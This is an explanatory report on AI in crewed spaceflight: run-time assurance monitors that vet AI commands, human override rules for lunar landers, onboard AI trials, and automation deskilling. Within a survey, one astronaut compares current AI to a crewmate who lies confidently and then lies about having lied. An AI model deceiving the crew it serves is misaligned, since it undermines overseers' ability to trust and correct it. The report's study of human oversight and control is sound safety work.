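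Their split between gathering information and changing the vehicle is useful, but many tests do both. The test that supported the false-alarm explanation, restarting the data-relay computer, also changed the vehicle. In the cooling failure of 2013, controllers moved the suspect valve through its whole range to learn what was wrong with it. An agent confined to questions and photographs would have needed a crew member's approval to do that. On a bad day the crew might have to approve dozens of such tests, and they may stop reading the requests carefully after the first ten.

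### A monitor for every command

The crew cannot practically approve every decision when a machine makes many small ones in quick succession, such as the continual thrust corrections a spacecraft may need while docking. A neural network that has learned to steer by trial and error may also be too complicated for engineers to check fully in advance.

Run-time assurance places a simpler program, which engineers can verify, between a complex controller and the thrusters to check every command before it takes effect. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes the US Air Force Research Laboratory's work on this method for satellites that fly close to one another.

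The complex controller proposes a command, and the monitor calculates whether that command would keep the spacecraft within a set of limits. If it would, the monitor passes the command on unchanged. If not, monitors commonly respond in one of two ways. One kind switches to a verified backup controller, which might simply brake. The other looks for the safe command closest to the proposed one. If the proposed command is u_des, the monitor chooses the command u that minimizes ‖u − u_des‖² while staying within every limit.

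The limits must allow for the time needed to recover. A spacecraft approaching at speed v, with a maximum braking rate of a, needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 2 metres per second, with thrusters that can reduce the speed by 0.02 metres per second every second, it needs 100 metres. A monitor that triggers braking only when the ship is 50 metres away is too late to prevent a collision, even though the ship is still 25 seconds from impact at its current speed.

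Hobbs and colleagues used limits on distance, speed, temperature, fuel, battery charge and the direction in which a sensitive camera may point. Spacecraft already have a crude version of this protection called safe mode, in which a craft with a fault stops its work, charges its batteries and tries to contact Earth. The new monitors are meant to correct an unsafe command and continue the mission.

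The evidence comes from simulations and laboratory work, including a room where flying drones stand in for satellites. Some neural networks that trained with a monitor came to depend on it to take over in risky situations. The researchers remedied this by penalising the networks during training whenever the monitor intervened. They have also built prototype screens to help a human supervisor understand the interventions, but have not yet tested how well the screens work.

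In a habitat, a monitor could stop an AI agent from letting the pressure fall too far or draining the batteries that run the air supply. It would need a number for each limit and a reliable measurement to check against it. If its ammonia reading came from a faulty computer, as in 2015, the monitor would enforce the wrong decision. Limits can also conflict. For example, closing the ventilation to contain ammonia also keeps fresh air out of the module.

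When limits on the AI conflict, somebody has to decide which takes priority. In the Air Force prototype, human supervisors can rank the limits, change their values or turn them off. In a settlement, the power to change those settings would matter at least as much as the power to override a single command. A minimum oxygen level would constrain the AI equally well whether it was set by the residents, an agency on Earth or the software's supplier, but the residents would probably care who had chosen it.

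A monitor can check commands from a person as easily as from a neural network. Pilots might welcome a monitor that stopped them flying into a space station, but they might be less happy if it stopped them because a sensor had failed.

### What astronauts asked for

*Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions* (Anderson, 2026) reports an online survey of people who might have to live with onboard AI. Stephanie Anderson, an engineer in the space industry, invited 123 people from NASA's astronaut and analog astronaut offices to take it in the summer of 2025. Twenty-seven started it and 25 finished.

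None of the respondents favoured fully autonomous AI. About 59% chose a collaborative role for AI in decisions and 52% chose human-driven decisions with AI as a tool, so some must have picked both. Anderson also gave them four situations, ranging from routine checks to a micrometeorite puncture leaking cabin air. The most popular role was generally an assistant that carries out commands under supervision. Nearly all respondents wanted humans to be able to override the AI at all times. NASA's rule is less strict because it makes an exception for dangerous transitions. In one situation, 92% wanted the AI to work without error at least 99% of the time.

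The survey is small, and only eight of the 27 respondents had flown in space. Anderson calculates a margin of error of about 17.6 percentage points, but that assumes a random sample. The respondents volunteered, and may have had stronger views about AI than those who ignored the invitation. Even a random sample of 25 could have missed a minority view. If 12 of the 123 favoured full autonomy, there would be about a one-in-twenty chance that the sample included none of them.

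The written comments vary more than the percentages. One person would feel more comfortable with an AI that had outperformed humans in tests, even if it could not explain every decision. Another compared current AI to a crewmate who lies confidently, then lies about having lied, and would never be allowed to fly. A third wanted to freeze the software before launch so that engineers could test an identical copy on Earth. One respondent judged acceptable risk by whether the AI could cause harm faster than a person could prevent it, which is close to the idea of time to effect.

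The survey recorded what 25 people preferred in mid-2025, based on the AI they knew. It did not test whether they would make better decisions with an assistant than with a more independent system. Their preferences still matter, because a crew that distrusts the software may switch it off or waste time checking everything it does. All 25 wanted to help develop and train any AI they would fly with.

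### The argument over the Moon landers

NASA requires that a lunar lander's crew be able to take control from the automatic system. In March 2026, NASA's inspector general reported that NASA and SpaceX disagreed about whether SpaceX's Starship lander was meeting this requirement, and that the risk was following a "worsening trend", according to *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026) on SpacePolicyOnline. *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA's Return to the Moon*, a later summary by the inspector general's office, still describes the matter as a disagreement.

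SpaceX and NASA disagree about whether Starship's design does what NASA intended with its rule on manual control. SpaceX has not rejected the rule itself. *NASA and SpaceX remain at odds over Starship's manual lunar landing controls* (2026) quotes the inspector general as noting the company's "stated acknowledgment and commitment". Blue Origin had not yet made its key decisions on manual control for the other lander at the time of the report.

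NASA's 2021 rules require, at a minimum, that the crew be able to bypass the automatic guidance and command the flight-control system directly. A lander that only let astronauts pick a new landing site from a computer's list would not meet this requirement. The crew also needs displays or windows good enough to fly by, and the vehicle must handle well.

The inspector general's immediate concern was that SpaceX was approaching its critical design review, after which changes become slow and expensive. If the two sides did not agree on a solution before the review, automation might become the only way to land, or late changes might delay the mission. The inspector general thought this made SpaceX more likely to ask for a waiver. Under the 2021 rules, such a waiver needs the support of NASA's senior engineering, safety and medical officials, as well as the head of human exploration.

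NASA has granted one before, for the Crew Dragon capsule that SpaceX flies to the space station. ArcaMax reports that Crew Dragon has made all its station dockings automatically. This is the best evidence that a SpaceX vehicle can operate without a pilot. But SpaceX flew a cargo Dragon for years before carrying people, and it will have no comparable experience with the Starship lander. Boeing's Starliner capsule does have manual control, which its commander, Butch Wilmore, used in June 2024 when several thrusters failed on the way to the station.

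The contract calls for an uncrewed demonstration before the crew lands. One success would be encouraging but could not establish that the automation was reliable. A company would need about 90 successful landings in a row to show from landings alone, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one in 30 fails. SpaceX will have to rely mainly on simulations and tests of individual parts, which can miss the unforeseen problems that a human pilot is supposed to handle.

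Manual control would need evidence too. The Starship lander is about 52 metres tall, more than seven times the height of the Apollo lander, and NASA's inspector general warned that it could tip over on the rough ground near the Moon's south pole. An astronaut near the top would have to judge the slope and the lander's sideways drift from a great height, perhaps through dust. A person might do worse than the computer in most landings. NASA can still reasonably require manual control, because the astronaut would only have to do better than a computer that has already failed or is heading for a boulder.

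NASA accepted the inspector general's recommendation to re-review the Crew Dragon waiver for lessons that apply to the landers. The inspector general regards manual control as part of "an essential crew survival strategy". Controllers on Earth could not fly the last part of the descent because of the round-trip delay of at least 2.6 seconds, and they would have no means of rescuing the crew from the lunar surface after a bad landing.

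### Should people always have the last word?

Most of the astronauts in Anderson's survey would say yes. For some faults, though, there is no time to use an override. If a lander's engines cut out 20 metres above the Moon, it would hit the ground in about five seconds, at 8 metres per second. A computer could detect the loss of thrust and command a backup engine almost at once. An astronaut would first have to notice, understand what had happened and find the right control. Asking the astronaut for permission would use up much of the time the computer was meant to save.

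People can still have a say in such an action, but only in advance. The crew and engineers can decide before the descent which failures should trigger the backup engine, and rehearse the cases in which it should stay off. With slower systems, people can also reverse some actions afterwards, for example by reopening a valve that closed automatically. Oxygen vented into space cannot be recovered, so the case for requiring approval beforehand is stronger when an action is irreversible and the fault leaves enough time.

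A second difficulty is that human intervention can cause an accident. On 25 June 1997 Vasily Tsibliyev, the commander of the Russian space station Mir, tried to dock an uncrewed Progress cargo ship by remote control. Progress ships normally docked automatically, using a radar system called Kurs. Russia had to buy Kurs from Ukraine and wanted to know whether crews could dock the ships without it.

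Kurs was off for the test, so Tsibliyev steered the cargo ship by a television picture sent from it, without automatic readings of its distance or speed. He realised too late that the ship was approaching too fast. It struck a solar panel and then the Spektr module, and air began to leak out. The crew disconnected or cut the cables running through Spektr's hatchway to seal the module off. All three survived, but the station lost much of its power.

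The people who planned the test had asked Tsibliyev to fly and had taken away the measurements along with the automation, so the collision does not show that the automatic system should have kept control. In the terms that Parasuraman and his colleagues later used, the planners moved both acting and gathering information back to a human, when only the first was necessary. With reliable readings of distance and speed, Tsibliyev might have braked in time. A run-time monitor could have braked for him, but it would have needed the same readings.

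The crew's response also counts in favour of human control, because no automatic system on Mir could have cut the cables and closed the hatch. Any judgment about who should be in charge has to consider both that people caused the accident and that they kept it from getting worse.

Giving automatic systems only the few actions that cannot wait, and letting the crew decide the rest, is more defensible than giving either people or the AI the last word every time. The automatic actions should be reversible where possible. Never letting people overrule the AI would be the worst of the three options, because the crew could not correct mistakes in its design, and a crew near Mars could not wait for Earth to send a software update. Earth can help set the limits in advance and advise on decisions that are not urgent. The crew would have to practise taking over, since they may lose the skill if they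 never use it.

NASA's override rule allows for both difficulties by making an exception where manual control would cause a catastrophe. The exception is hardest to apply when nobody knows the facts. In the ammonia case, suppose an astronaut wants to reopen the module to reach medicine that a crewmate needs. The software should refuse if the leak is real, because the override could kill the whole crew, but refusing on a false alarm could kill the patient. The software cannot determine whether the leak is real from the sensor that raised the alarm. A hand-held ammonia detector that shares no electronics with the ship would give the crew an independent reading, which would help them more than any rule about who has final authority.

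## What have AI systems done so far on spacecraft and with crews?

AI software has flown a probe and driven rovers with nobody aboard. When working with people, it has mostly answered questions or given advice, usually in simulated missions on Earth. None of these trials gave the AI control of equipment that was keeping someone alive. There is therefore much better evidence about whether AI can plan a drive or diagnose a known fault than about how it would share control of a habitat.

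### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

In October 1998 NASA launched Deep Space 1, a probe with 12 new technologies to test in flight. One was an AI program called Remote Agent, written by NASA's Ames Research Center and its Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). Controllers usually send a spacecraft a list of detailed commands with a time for each, but Remote Agent could work from goals. Its two goals for the flight were to spend an hour a day working out the probe's position and to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000, *Remote Agent Experiment*).

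Remote Agent had three main parts. A planner used a model of the spacecraft to turn the goals into a timetable. For example, the probe's position was worked out from photographs of asteroids, so the planner scheduled the photographs and any turn needed to point the camera beforehand. An executive broke each task into commands and checked that they took effect. A diagnostic program called Livingstone compared sensor readings with the behaviour its model predicted, and looked for faults that would explain any mismatch. If no quick repair worked, the executive put the probe into a safe, idle state and requested a new plan.

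Remote Agent was an AI agent that learned nothing from data and instead used models its engineers wrote by hand. It had only 32 megabytes of memory and at most 45% of a 20-megahertz processor, according to *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999).

The mission's managers limited what could go wrong. Remote Agent controlled only some of the probe's systems, including its engine, camera and pointing. According to Havelund, Lowry and colleagues in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, a single command from Earth or from the probe's own fault protection could shut it off. The team had planned a cautious 12-hour trial followed by a six-day one, but had to compress the longer trial into two days. After a separate fault on the probe used up some of the time, the managers agreed to skip the 12-hour trial.

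The two-day run began on the morning of 17 May 1999. The planner took longer to find a valid first plan than it had in rehearsal, because the list of asteroids on the probe differed from the one on the ground. Engineers then simulated a camera switch stuck in the "on" position, and Remote Agent made a new plan that allowed for the extra power. It took the navigation pictures and started the ion engine.

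At about seven the next morning, the engineers realised that the engine had not stopped when it should have. The probe was healthy, but the executive was no longer carrying out its plan. The engineers used low-level commands to get more information and then ended the run, with about 70% of the test objectives complete.

### The timing fault

Two parts of the executive, running at the same time, were each waiting for the other. Havelund and colleagues explain that this kind of fault arises when one part of a program checks for changes, finds none, and goes to sleep until a signal wakes it. If the signal arrives just after the check but before the sleep, that part misses it and may wait forever. Programmers can prevent this by making the check and the sleep a single step that nothing can interrupt, but they had not done so in this part of the executive.

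Havelund and colleagues had found the same kind of error in another part of the executive in 1997. They used a model checker, a tool that works through every order in which parallel tasks could run. Turning the code into a model small enough to check took them about 12 person-weeks, and the checking took about a week. They found five errors, four of them timing problems of this general kind. They did not study the part that later failed in flight.

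In ordinary testing on Earth, the team had run the program about 3,000 times without seeing the fault, according to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999). If those runs had been a fair sample of flight conditions, they would have shown with 95% confidence that the fault occurred less than once in 1,000 runs. It then occurred on the first flight, so the timing on the probe probably differed from that on the ground. The most realistic testbeds were also scarce, and on one of them the team could run only ten tests in four weeks.

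The engineers found the error by the afternoon and quickly wrote a patch. The mission managers decided not to send it to the probe because nobody had tested it enough. Instead, the engineers designed and tested a new six-hour run overnight, and the managers accepted the small risk that the fault would recur. On 21 May Remote Agent completed the remaining objectives. It responded to three failures that the engineers had simulated: it restarted an electronics unit that appeared to have failed, recognised a false sensor reading, and switched to other thrusters when one seemed to be stuck.

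A second real fault occurred during this run when a message about the ion engine never reached Remote Agent, so its estimate of the engine's state was wrong. The error happened to do no harm. The team had known that lost messages could cause such errors, but considered a fix beyond the scope of the experiment.

In its announcement, JPL credited Remote Agent with supplying "all the clues" to its own fault. Bernard and colleagues give more of the credit to people, who noticed that the engine was still running, queried the software and traced the error. The probe was about 60 million miles away, so each question and answer took around 11 minutes, but they had plenty of time because the engine was only gently pushing an empty spacecraft. The same freeze in a program that controlled a cabin's air supply could have been an emergency.

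In *The Remote Agent Experiment*, a talk about debugging the software in flight, Garret (2012) called the project a technological success but "a political disaster". He said that no interplanetary spacecraft had been under fully autonomous control since. Even Deep Space 1 was not fully autonomous, because many of its systems stayed outside Remote Agent's control.

### Driving on Mars

Human drivers have planned the routes of NASA's Mars rovers for 28 years. They study pictures and slopes, then mark waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. On Perseverance, which landed in 2021, software steers between the waypoints, scanning up to 15 metres ahead for hazards and planning a way around them. In June 2025 the rover drove a record 411.7 metres in one Martian day. Futurism's *NASA Now Letting Mars Rover Drive Autonomously* quotes a JPL researcher as saying that more than 90% of the rover's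 journey has relied on autonomous driving. That figure refers to the steering, and people still chose the rover's destinations and approximate routes.

Since late 2023, Perseverance has also had an onboard planner that adjusts its schedule. A schedule sent from Earth has to allow extra time and power for each task because nobody knows exactly how long it will take. If the rover finishes early, the planner can use what is left over. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, describe how making these decisions on board reduces wasted time and energy. The planner has raised the rover's scientific productivity by more than 10%, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026). This is better evidence of practical value than the Remote Agent flight, a 35-hour demonstration, because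 it comes from a working mission.

In December 2025, JPL tried using Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic, to plan routes for the Perseverance rover. Human drivers had always done this part of the job. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that the rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December along routes that Claude had drafted.

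Engineers first gave Claude data and advice from their years of driving the rover. Claude then used pictures taken from orbit and maps of the slopes to identify features such as boulders and sand ripples. It joined ten-metre segments into a path, revised its own draft, and wrote the result in the language engineers use to command the rover.

JPL describes the route as created "without the input of human route planners", but that can apply only to the draft. Anthropic reports in *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* that JPL's engineers reviewed the plans and made minor changes. The drivers adjusted the route in one narrow corridor because ground-level pictures, which Claude had not seen, showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly. Sand is a serious hazard to rovers. NASA's Spirit got stuck in it in 2009 and never got out.

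The engineers also ran the commands through a "digital twin", a software copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending them to Mars. Perseverance's own software could steer around obstacles during the drive. Because of these safeguards, the two successful drives are weak evidence of how an unchecked plan would have done. They show that a general-purpose language model could produce a route that experts were willing to use after small corrections.

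According to Anthropic, the engineers estimate that Claude will halve the time needed to plan routes. This seems plausible, but Anthropic has a product to promote, and two drives are too few to test the estimate. All the planning and checking took place on Earth, so the method suits work that can wait, such as the next day's drive, but would not help a crew with an urgent problem such as a leak.

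### Two tests of Daphne-AT

Daphne-AT helps crews diagnose faults in life support, the equipment that supplies air, water, pressure and a tolerable temperature. Daniel Selva and his team at Texas A&M University developed it with NASA funding. It monitors readings such as oxygen and carbon dioxide levels, alerts the crew when one leaves its normal range, suggests causes and finds a repair procedure. People can ask it questions in ordinary language, but most of its answers come from a database of components, known faults and procedures instead of a large language model.

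The team tested it in a laboratory and in NASA's HERA habitat, with different results.

| | Laboratory | HERA |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 12 graduate students | 8 crews of 4, including engineers and pilots |
| Setting | Virtual-reality copy of HERA | The habitat itself, for 45 days per crew |
| Comparison | 5 faults with the assistant and 5 without | With and without the assistant |
| Time to resolve faults | Shorter with the assistant | No significant difference |

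The students also resolved more faults with Daphne-AT and found the work less mentally demanding. Their overall awareness of the situation did not change significantly, although they reported a better understanding of it.

*Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions*, by Selva, Josan and colleagues, describes the first HERA mission, in late 2021. Each of the four crew members dealt with six faults alone, and then the whole crew worked on six harder ones. They had the assistant for half the faults in each set. The researchers wrote that all results so far showed significant improvements. The later HERA result is a reason to be wary of relying on early findings from a few people.

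Selva told Texas A&M Engineering that differences in training and experience probably explain part of the gap. The HERA crews had more time with the assistant and more practice at resolving faults, and the researchers had only a limited number of faults to give them. This is plausible because someone who already knows how to fix a failed fan gains little from software that finds the procedure. If that is the whole explanation, Daphne-AT would help beginners and people who had forgotten their training, but an experienced crew would hardly need it for familiar faults.

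Whether people worked alone or in a group could also matter. A student working alone has nobody else to ask. A crew of four can divide the search, but they also have to agree on a diagnosis, and an assistant may not speed up that discussion. Comparing the faults that HERA crew members handled alone with those they handled together would help test this explanation.

Another possibility is that diagnosis took up only a small part of the total time. If a repair took 20 minutes and diagnosis took four of them, an assistant that halved the diagnosis time would save two minutes, or 10% of the total. That benefit could be real but hard to detect when the whole job is timed.

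The HERA study may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit. If Daphne-AT saved a crew two minutes on average, but the saving typically varied by about four minutes from one crew to the next, a standard statistical test on eight crews would miss the benefit roughly three times in four. Counting the 32 people separately would make a miss much less likely, but would be valid only for faults they handled alone. The laboratory study was even smaller, and small studies that find an effect tend to exaggerate it.

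Experience is a good explanation, but these two studies cannot separate it from the others because they differed in participants, setting and amount of practice. To isolate experience, researchers would have to give beginners and trained crews the same faults in the same habitat.

Neither result shows how useful the assistant would be with a fault nobody had foreseen. Daphne-AT got most of its knowledge of faults and repairs from HERA's existing procedures. In the 2013 cooling failure, the station's controllers had to work out for themselves why a valve was malfunctioning.

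### Language models and crews

The space station had an AI assistant before modern language models were available. CIMON, a floating ball with a face on its screen, arrived in 2018 and used IBM's Watson software to help astronauts with structured tasks. According to *NealAI*, by Knestel, Mayershofer and colleagues, other groups have since reported running language models on the station but have published little about how well they worked.

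NealAI is a chat assistant from the German Aerospace Center and the European Space Agency. In July 2025 a crew member on the International Space Station used it while controlling four robots in a mock Martian landscape in Germany. The robots were a humanoid, two four-legged machines and a rover. The language model ran on a computer beside the robots, so the test did not involve AI running in space.

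When the astronaut typed a question, the model sorted it into one of five categories, such as the day's goals or how to operate a robot's camera. Other software then fetched the relevant facts, including what the robot could do at that moment, and the model used those facts to write an answer. A final check blocked answers that had nothing to do with the mission.

The astronaut first asked about five prepared topics in his own words and received accurate answers. The system had more trouble with his own questions. NealAI correctly named the two robots that resembled dogs, but wrongly identified one of them, Bert, as the fastest robot. When he asked how fast that was, the system rejected the question as off-topic because it kept no memory of the conversation. It made up an answer when he asked how to realign part of the display. When he asked for Bert's speed by name, it replied that it had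 no information.

Afterwards, he rated the assistant between 3 and 5 on a scale from 0 to 6, giving it a 3 for its knowledge of the mission. His ratings are useful to the designers, but they come from one person after a few minutes of unscripted questions and can't show how other astronauts would judge it.

In a larger test without an astronaut, one of the researchers judged 76% of NealAI's answers to 387 questions to be correct. Many errors began when the model sorted a question into the wrong category. When this happened with questions about the control screen, only 5% of the answers were correct, because the model never received the information it needed.

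With a description of the selected robot and its available actions, the model correctly sorted 74% of questions about specific actions, up from 48% without it. But its accuracy on questions about manual control fell from 90% to 71%. Knestel and colleagues suspect that the model was too small to handle the extra detail and plan to try a larger one. They used a small model from 2025 partly because computing power on a spacecraft would be limited. The error rates therefore indicate what a crew might have to accept from modest hardware, but they may greatly overstate the errors that models of the 2030s would make.

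*Human-AI Interaction in Space* (Hilgers, Vanderdonckt and Vatavu, 2025) tested a voice assistant called Harmony with seven analog astronauts, aged 21 to 31, who spent two weeks at the Mars Desert Research Station in Utah. They used Harmony once in a classroom before the mission and three times during it, the last time outdoors in spacesuits when they were tired.

The researchers gave participants situations to ask the assistant about, such as a crewmate's dislocated shoulder, a failed water supply or pancakes made from dehydrated ingredients. Participants then rated qualities such as how useful, trustworthy and easy to learn the assistant seemed. The experiment didn't measure whether they purified the water correctly or treated the shoulder safely, so they could have rated the assistant highly even if its medical advice was wrong.

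The sessions also differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of the harsh setting. By the last session, the participants were more tired, more restricted in their movements and more familiar with Harmony. A second group using the assistant on the same schedule in an ordinary building would have helped separate these effects.

Harmony's designers first built a version that could run without a connection. During the mission they switched to GPT-3.5-turbo, an online model from OpenAI, because it gave faster and more relevant answers. A crew on Mars couldn't make the same switch because of the communication delay. GPT-3.5-turbo was already old when the study appeared, and smaller models have improved greatly since then, so a crew today might lose less quality by running the software on board.

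### A medical assistant and a pair of robotic hands

A ship to Mars may have no doctor aboard, or its doctor may fall ill. Google and NASA have built a prototype called the Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant to help astronauts identify a medical condition and choose a treatment. Google Cloud describes it as a proof of concept for use when no doctor is aboard or contact with Earth is limited.

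Google and NASA trained their AI medical assistant on spaceflight medical literature and tested it on simulated cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Google, NASA test AI medical assistant*. They assessed it with a common medical education framework. CIOTech Outlook's *NASA, Google Build AI Medical Assistant for Deep-Space Missions* (2025) reports 88% accuracy for ankle injuries. This figure is secondhand and should not carry much weight. An ankle injury is also a forgiving test because the patient can usually wait for a doctor on Earth to reply, which may not be true of severe bleeding or a blocked airway.

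Simulated cases also leave out much of the work of medicine. The assistant might recommend the right scan, but a frightened crew member with little medical training would still have to hold the probe in the right place and notice if the picture was poor.

Google and NASA are developing a robot that would spend most of its time carrying equipment, organising tools and helping with maintenance, Infobae reports. In a medical emergency, it could help take a patient's vital signs or perform a simple ultrasound scan under the supervision of the crew's medical officer. The developers do not intend it to make clinical decisions.

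The robot remains a research project. The team trains its software to make movements in simulation before the robot handles real objects, and has tried about 15 compact computers to find one that can run the software on little power. The team eventually wants astronauts to direct the robot with simple spoken instructions. Medical use will need much stricter testing than cargo handling, because a robot that presses too hard with an ultrasound probe can hurt somebody.

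### AI with authority and people aboard

Remote Agent had authority over an engine, but it could leave the probe idle while it made a new plan. Perseverance can also stop and wait for instructions if it meets something unexpected. An occupied habitat can't pause like this because its occupants always need breathable air. The success of Perseverance's planner on Mars is therefore good evidence for using similar software to schedule an empty base's power or a robot's working day, but weaker evidence for letting AI manage the air in an occupied base.

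The crews who worked with AI have not tested it under comparable pressure. The longest of these trials lasted 45 days, a small fraction of the length of a Mars mission. HERA's participants included skilled professionals, but among the language-model trials, only NealAI's involved a working astronaut. The faults were simulated, and all participants knew that help was nearby. No crew has yet tested the ammonia-alarm prototype.

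To test whether crews follow an AI's advice, researchers could simulate unfamiliar faults, since creating a real air leak would be unethical. They could also impose a Mars-like communication delay and let the AI carry out some actions itself. The AI's diagnosis should sometimes be wrong, to test whether the crew notices in time. Researchers would need about 34 crews for an 80% chance of detecting an effect as modest as the two-minute saving in the Daphne-AT example. At 45 days per crew, that would occupy a habitat like HERA for more than four years.

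## What happens to a crew's skill and judgement after years of relying on AI?

The longest trial of an AI assistant with a crew lasted 45 days, so nobody has measured the effects of years of reliance. The nearest evidence comes from factories, experiments and hospitals. Engineers and psychologists worried about reliance on automation long before modern AI. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that the more advanced an automatic system is, the more may depend on the person who has to step in when it fails.

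### The faults left for people

Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants, where designers automated the tasks they could and left the rest to the operators. Machines did the routine work, and operators took over when something went wrong, which was the hardest part of the job and the one they had practised least.

Suppose a Mars base has 200 equipment faults a year and a crew of four. Without AI, each person would deal with 50 of them. If an AI resolved 198, each person would handle one every two years on average. Over a three-year mission, only six faults would reach the crew, and if they were assigned at random, each person would have about an 18% chance of never handling one. Those six would also tend to be the hardest, because the AI had already failed to fix them. If the AI improved and resolved 199 faults a year, the base would run better, but each person would get half as much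 practice.

Bainbridge described how experienced plant operators change a setting with a few smooth actions, while beginners overshoot and have to correct. She expected operators who only watched to become more like beginners. An out-of-practice astronaut responding to a fault might add too much oxygen to a cabin, vent some, then add too much again. She might not know whether the fault or her own corrections were making the gauge swing.

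Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Some arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but a crew woken by an alarm would have to act without that preparation.

Even highly motivated people can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens, so watching the automation closely doesn't solve the problem. Alarms can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a cabin has a slow leak and the controller keeps adding nitrogen, the pressure will look normal until the tank is nearly empty. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". In its account of her argument, *The ironies of human factors* (2025) explains that the people watching must also be skilled, or they won't know what to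 look for.

She also worried that the automated plants of her day depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. In a settlement, the founders might have trained for years on manual controls that their children might never use. However, her paper is an argument based on industrial experience and a handful of studies, and does not measure how fast skills fade.

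### When the automation stops working

Researchers pooled 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions and calculated correlations, which can run from −1 to 1. More automation went with better performance while the automation worked (about 0.5) and worse performance when it broke down and people had to take over (about −0.3). With more automation, people also tended to understand the situation less well. Some experiments, however, found that more automation did not worsen performance after a breakdown.

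The harm seemed most likely when the automation went beyond analysing information and helped choose the action. This suggests that a crew would be better prepared for a failure if the AI usually explained the likely causes of a fault and left the crew to choose the repair, although this would make repairs slower on ordinary days.

The human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces, which they consider different in kind from simple ones. Short experiments also give people little time to forget a skill, so they are better evidence of lost attention than of the effects of several years without practice.

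Hospitals provide more realistic evidence. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics during the three months before the clinics introduced the AI and the three months after. Once the clinics had the AI, they switched it on or off according to the date, so the researchers could see how the doctors performed without it.

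Before they began using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, on days when they worked without it, that rate was 22.4%. The doctors had almost 28 years of experience on average, so beginners who had never learned to work unaided could not explain the drop.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, objected in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might only have changed their habits.

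Two of the study's other results are reasons for caution. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before it arrived. This could mean that the workload or the mix of patients had changed, or that the doctors were looking less carefully both with and without the AI. Advanced adenomas matter most, and the number found per examination hardly changed.

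A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

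| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only statistically significant change was that less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI. The trial could still have missed a moderate loss of skill, since the experienced doctors' results are consistent with a fall of about five percentage points.

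Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish drop may have been temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. A three-year study at one centre by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in unaided detection, according to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. However, the study team included developers of the software.

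These results are less reassuring for a crew than for a hospital. Most of the Norwegian doctors did dozens of examinations after losing the AI, so an average over that period could hide a poor first week, and a crew might have only one chance to restart its oxygen supply. The doctors also kept handling the instrument and looking at the screen while the AI was on, whereas a crew gets no practice from a repair the AI does by itself.

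### How much to trust it

People over-rely on an AI when they accept its wrong answers, and under-rely on it when they reject its right ones. Their trust is calibrated when they rely on the AI most where it is most reliable.

Suppose an AI diagnoses 90% of faults correctly and an astronaut diagnoses 70% correctly. She overrules the AI 20% of the time but cannot tell when it is wrong. Together they will be right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86% of the time, compared with 90% if she never overruled it. She improves on the AI only if she is right more often than it is in the cases where she overrules it.

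*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) reports that these combinations often did worse in decision tasks and showed more promise in creative ones. They were also more likely to succeed where people outperformed the AI to begin with.

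A team can do worse than its better partner would alone and still do better than its human members would unaided, so these results are no reason to send a crew without AI. The AI systems tested are also old now, but Sánchez (2026) reports a similar result for the somewhat newer GPT-4 in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez also describes a trial in which wrong advice from an AI misled doctors even though they had been taught about its limits.

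*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a response to the work by Vaccaro and colleagues, argues that researchers should include human learning in their experiments and test its effect, because people need to learn to adapt how they work with AI. A crew would have years to learn how its AI behaves, far longer than most experiments allow. But people learn when to trust a system by finding out when it was wrong, and a remote crew may rarely find out.

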